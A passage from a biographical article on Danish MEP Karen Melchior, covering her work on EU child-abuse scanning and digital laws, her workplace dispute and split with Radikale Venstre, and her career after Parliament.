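Melchior says the committee never debated most of this. Ylva Johansson, the Commissioner behind the proposal and a member of Fritzon's party, came to one of the negotiating meetings, which Melchior calls unheard of for a committee opinion. The committee's chair then ruled the amendments on encryption, detection and blocking out of scope. Members of several groups protested in a letter, without success. FEMM's opinion is dated 28 June 2023.

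Supporters of detection base their case on the harm to children. The temporary rules let companies scan voluntarily. *Why the EU’s temporary law allowing companies to detect child sexual abuse*, from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of such abuse, argues that extending these rules would preserve existing protection without asking companies for anything new. On the mandatory plan, the Swedish MEP Evin Incir told reporters that the technology was ready. The German broadcaster DW contrasted her claim with the doubts of the cryptographer Bart Preneel, one of some 800 researchers who signed an open letter opposing the plan. The disagreement is partly technical. If software makes many mistakes with new images, police could lose time they need for real cases.

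In November 2023, Parliament adopted much of Melchior's view. Its position excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from detection orders and limited the orders to people or groups under reasonable suspicion, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. In *No Government scanning of your messages*, Melchior credits pressure from herself, colleagues, campaigners and experts. She may well have helped, but the change had begun before FEMM voted. Javier Zarzalejos, the lead rapporteur, supported the proposal's aims, and his April 2023 draft already limited scanning in encrypted services to metadata (information about messages, not their contents), according to the European Parliament's *New legislation to fight child sexual abuse online*.

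She voted for the temporary rules in 2021, expecting a permanent law that respected privacy. In April 2024 she voted against extending them because there was still no such law and she thought the rules probably broke EU law. The permanent law was still under negotiation in July 2026, after her term had ended. That month, Renew Europe's negotiator, Hilde Vautmans, welcomed a text that excluded end-to-end encryption from any duty to scan, but called the safeguard partial (Renew Europe, 2026).

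### Data and digital identity

The Data Act governs the data collected by connected products such as cars and household appliances. Melchior negotiated JURI's opinion on it for Renew, and the committee voted on 24 January 2023. She wanted to give citizens control of their data and stop companies or governments from abusing it. The final law gives users a right to the data their devices generate and lets public bodies demand data from companies only in cases of exceptional need.

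She also writes that she "led negotiations" in JURI on the European digital identity wallet, an app for proving one's identity and storing documents such as diplomas. Parltrack's *Activities of Karen MELCHIOR related to 2021/0136(COD)* lists her as a shadow rapporteur, so she led only for Renew. One of her seven amendments would have let other software connect to the wallet through a common interface defined by the Commission. The law adopted in 2024 makes the wallet voluntary. It also requires an open source licence for the app's own code, which is close to the principle she had pressed for in the EU's own administration.

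## The break with Radikale Venstre and the end of her term

On 23 September 2021, the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet reported that assistants had complained about the working environment in Melchior's European Parliament office. Less than a year later she left Radikale Venstre, leaving the party with one of its two MEPs.

Melchior's lawyer, Troels Rovsing Koch, gave a detailed account of how the party handled the complaints in *Notat om håndtering af Karen Melchiors arbejdsmiljøsag* (2022), a memo dated 10 August, the day she left the party. Koch states that the memo is not an independent inquiry. He spoke only to Melchior and worked from the documents he had received. He had also accompanied her to a meeting with the party's leadership that spring, so he was judging a process in which he had taken her side. The dates and letters he cites are more reliable than his views on what the party intended.

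### The complaints and the party's response

The complaints went to the party's internal contact body (Kontaktinstans), which sent out its first assessment on 29 September 2021. Koch argues that the body had essentially reached its conclusions by then, before speaking to Melchior, and later only expanded them and added sanctions. He suspects that press coverage rushed the process. The timing is consistent with this, since the assessment came six days after the Ekstra Bladet article, but staff had also approached the contact body themselves, so it would have had something to assess without the article.

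The contact body then invited Melchior to informal talks to establish the facts. She declined until she knew what the complaints were about, and said several times that the party could anonymise them before showing them to her. The party later described her as uncooperative, which Koch thinks unfair.

On 12 October the contact body wrote to Melchior that nobody had complained of specific breaches of the party's conduct policy. It described its work as "not law, but sociology". It had talked to the people who came forward and was describing the general culture of a workplace. Melchior met the contact body on 1 November and disputed its account. The contact body issued its final assessment on 17 December and recommended serious sanctions.

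A workplace survey by the firm Mindwork followed in January 2022, and both sides accepted it as a central document. In the spring Melchior met the party's executive committee. Koch, who was there, writes that she had about 30 minutes to comment and answer questions, which he considers far too little for such a long and complicated case.

In May 2022 the party asked her to resign her seat immediately and barred her from its list at the next European election. Danish media reported the request on 21 May. The party's main board met that day, according to Radikale Venstre's conference papers, *Praktiske informationer om landsmødet 2022* (2022).

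According to Koch, the national chair and others accused Melchior of gross and repeated breaches of the conduct policy. The contact body and the executive committee also gave decisive weight to what they saw as her failure to recognise her own part in the problems. Koch reports these reasons to argue against them, so the party would probably have put them more strongly.

### Her reply

Koch's main objection is that nobody ever confronted Melchior with a specific breach. He finds no concrete incident in the contact body's material or in the survey, only a "general picture". He also points out that the contact body said in an October email that there were no complaints of specific breaches, yet the party later accused her of repeated breaches. If he quotes the email fairly, the party needed to explain this discrepancy.

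It is harder to know what the staff described. Melchior never saw what they told the contact body, and Koch did not interview them. He can therefore say that the party gave her no example, but he has little basis for saying that there were none.

The complaints were anonymous, and it is hard to answer a claim about your behaviour without knowing when or where it happened. Koch adds that employment law would not have allowed the use of anonymous information at all. But the party had reason to protect the people who worked for Melchior. An MEP's office is small, and even with the names removed, she could easily have worked out who had complained from an account of one meeting or phone call.

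Koch goes too far when he concludes that Melchior never had a chance to comment on the accusations. Elsewhere in the memo he writes that she disputed claims that she had a hot temper, contacted staff outside working hours and had difficulty working with them, including at the November meeting. She therefore knew at least the general subjects of the complaints by then. His better argument is that the party did not investigate her answers and instead took them as further proof that she lacked insight into her own conduct. If so, she could hardly have defended herself without making her position worse.

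He compares the process with the rules for public authorities, which must investigate a case properly, show the person concerned the evidence and hear their response before deciding. He finds that the party did none of this adequately but concedes that it had no legal duty to, because these rules do not bind private associations. A party can also decline to run a candidate for general political reasons, without proving misconduct. That defence is weaker once the party's chair has publicly or privately accused someone of breaking a written policy.

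The memo's other large complaint concerns the conflict between the party's two MEPs. Melchior's and Morten Helveg Petersen's offices worked together badly or not at all, and Koch writes that Melchior had for several years asked the party's leadership to deal with it. The contact body noted the conflict but kept it out of the workplace case. Melchior wanted this too, although the national chair had advised her to include it. Koch agrees with the decision but criticises the fact that nobody then took up the conflict elsewhere.

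According to Koch, the January survey showed that the conflict was harming the working environment in Melchior's office. He says the party acted on only some of the survey's recommendations and paid little attention to the conflict as an underlying cause. The memo does not include Petersen's version. The two MEPs usually voted the same way, so policy was probably not the main cause of the conflict, though members of the same group often vote together.

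The conflict may explain some of the strain in the office, but it does not refute complaints about how Melchior herself treated her staff. Koch does not deny that there was a problem, and at one point he refers to "the poor working environment" as a fact. He disputes its cause and how the party dealt with it.

He also writes that information given to the contact body kept appearing in Ekstra Bladet, which looked to him like a coordinated campaign. He admits that he cannot tell where the leaks came from, so the suggestion of a campaign has little support. He does not mention any complaint against Melchior to Parliament itself, but his subject was the party's procedure, so he might not have mentioned one even if it existed.

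Melchior announced her resignation from the party in a post whose Danish title means "Continuing in the European Parliament but leaving Radikale". She wrote that for almost a year the leadership had made clear that a fair process for her was not a priority, either inside the party or in the media. She said she had trusted the leadership to reach a reasonable decision and had been reluctant to admit that it would allow an unfair process. She added that she would not give up her principles in the hope of later favours.

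She was more conciliatory in a later post presenting Koch's memo, acknowledging that staff and managers can experience the same behaviour very differently and that the balance of power affects how people take what is said to them. She also said that the chemistry or the skills may simply be lacking between a manager and an employee.

### Why she kept her seat

The party could enforce only the part of its May decision that concerned its candidate list, because Melchior held her seat personally. Under the EU's 1976 act on European elections, MEPs serve five-year terms, vote as individuals and may not be bound by instructions.

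The request mattered to the party because, if she had agreed, her seat would have passed to the next candidate on its 2019 list and Radikale Venstre would still have had two MEPs. Instead, she left the party and kept her seat. The programme for the party's September 2022 conference lists a report from only one MEP, Petersen.

There is a reasonable democratic objection to this rule. Melchior's preference votes made up only about 6 per cent of the party's total in 2019. Most of the voters behind her seat had chosen the party or another of its candidates, and for the last two years of the term they had one Radikale MEP fewer. The argument for the rule is that a party able to recall its members could also punish them for how they vote. Koch writes that nobody had criticised Melchior's political work, so hers was not such a case, but the rule has to cover both kinds of case.

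Parliament's record lists her as an independent from 10 August 2022, but the Renew Europe group kept her as a member. Losing her place in the group would have harmed her work in Parliament far more than losing her party did, since she got her committee work through the group.

Much of the work she is known for came after she left Radikale Venstre, including her report on the EU's administration and her opinion on geo-blocking. JURI adopted its opinion on the AI Act less than four weeks after she left.

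She also continued to take positions on issues outside her committees. In September 2022 she co-signed a European trade union manifesto against deaths at work. The following summer she accused the Commission of selling out in its migration deal with Tunisia. Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte, whose party sat in Renew, was one of the three European leaders behind the deal.

### The 2024 election

In Denmark, candidates for the European Parliament must stand for a party. A party can run if it has won seats in the Danish or European Parliament, or if it collects enough declarations of support from voters. Danmarks Statistik's *Opgørelse af Europa-Parlamentsvalget den 9. juni 2024* (2024) puts the requirement at 70,680 declarations for that election, about four times the number of preference votes Melchior had won in 2019. To run again in Denmark, she would in practice have needed another established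 party to accept her as a candidate.

Melchior did not stand in the 2024 European Parliament election. Danmarks Statistik's *Valgte kandidater og stedfortrædere* (2024) lists neither her nor Petersen among the eleven parties' candidates, so Radikale Venstre contested the election without either of its MEPs elected in 2019.

Radikale Venstre fell from two seats to one, although Denmark now had fifteen seats instead of fourteen. Sigrid Friis won the party's seat with 63,093 preference votes, more than ten times as many as its next candidate.

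It is difficult to say whether the dispute with Melchior lost the party votes in 2024, because its electoral alliance had also changed. Its second seat in 2019 had depended on Alternativet's votes. In 2024 Alternativet joined the alliance of the Social Democrats and the Socialist People's Party, while Radikale Venstre allied with Venstre and the Moderates, a newer centrist party.

### After Parliament

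Since leaving Parliament, Melchior has advised Defend Democracy, a non-governmental organisation. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung lists her as a senior adviser there and says she draws on her experience as an MEP and a diplomat.

She is a senior adviser at CEPS, in the unit covering global governance, regulation, innovation and the digital economy. Her subjects include artificial intelligence, disinformation and European digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as the digital identity wallet she had worked on in JURI. She also works on EU enlargement, particularly Ukraine's accession, continuing the interest in the eastern neighbours she had pursued in Parliament's delegations.

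She still takes part in debates about Copenhagen. In June 2026 she published an opinion piece in the newspaper Politiken, *Lad os bruge 3-30-300-tommelfingerreglen i København* (2026), supporting a rule of thumb for green cities that calls for three trees in view from every home, 30 per cent tree cover in every neighbourhood and a park within 300 metres. She wanted the city to demand large green areas before it approves a master plan for new building, because green roofs and narrow strips of grass do not amount to a park. The byline describes her only as a former member of the city council.
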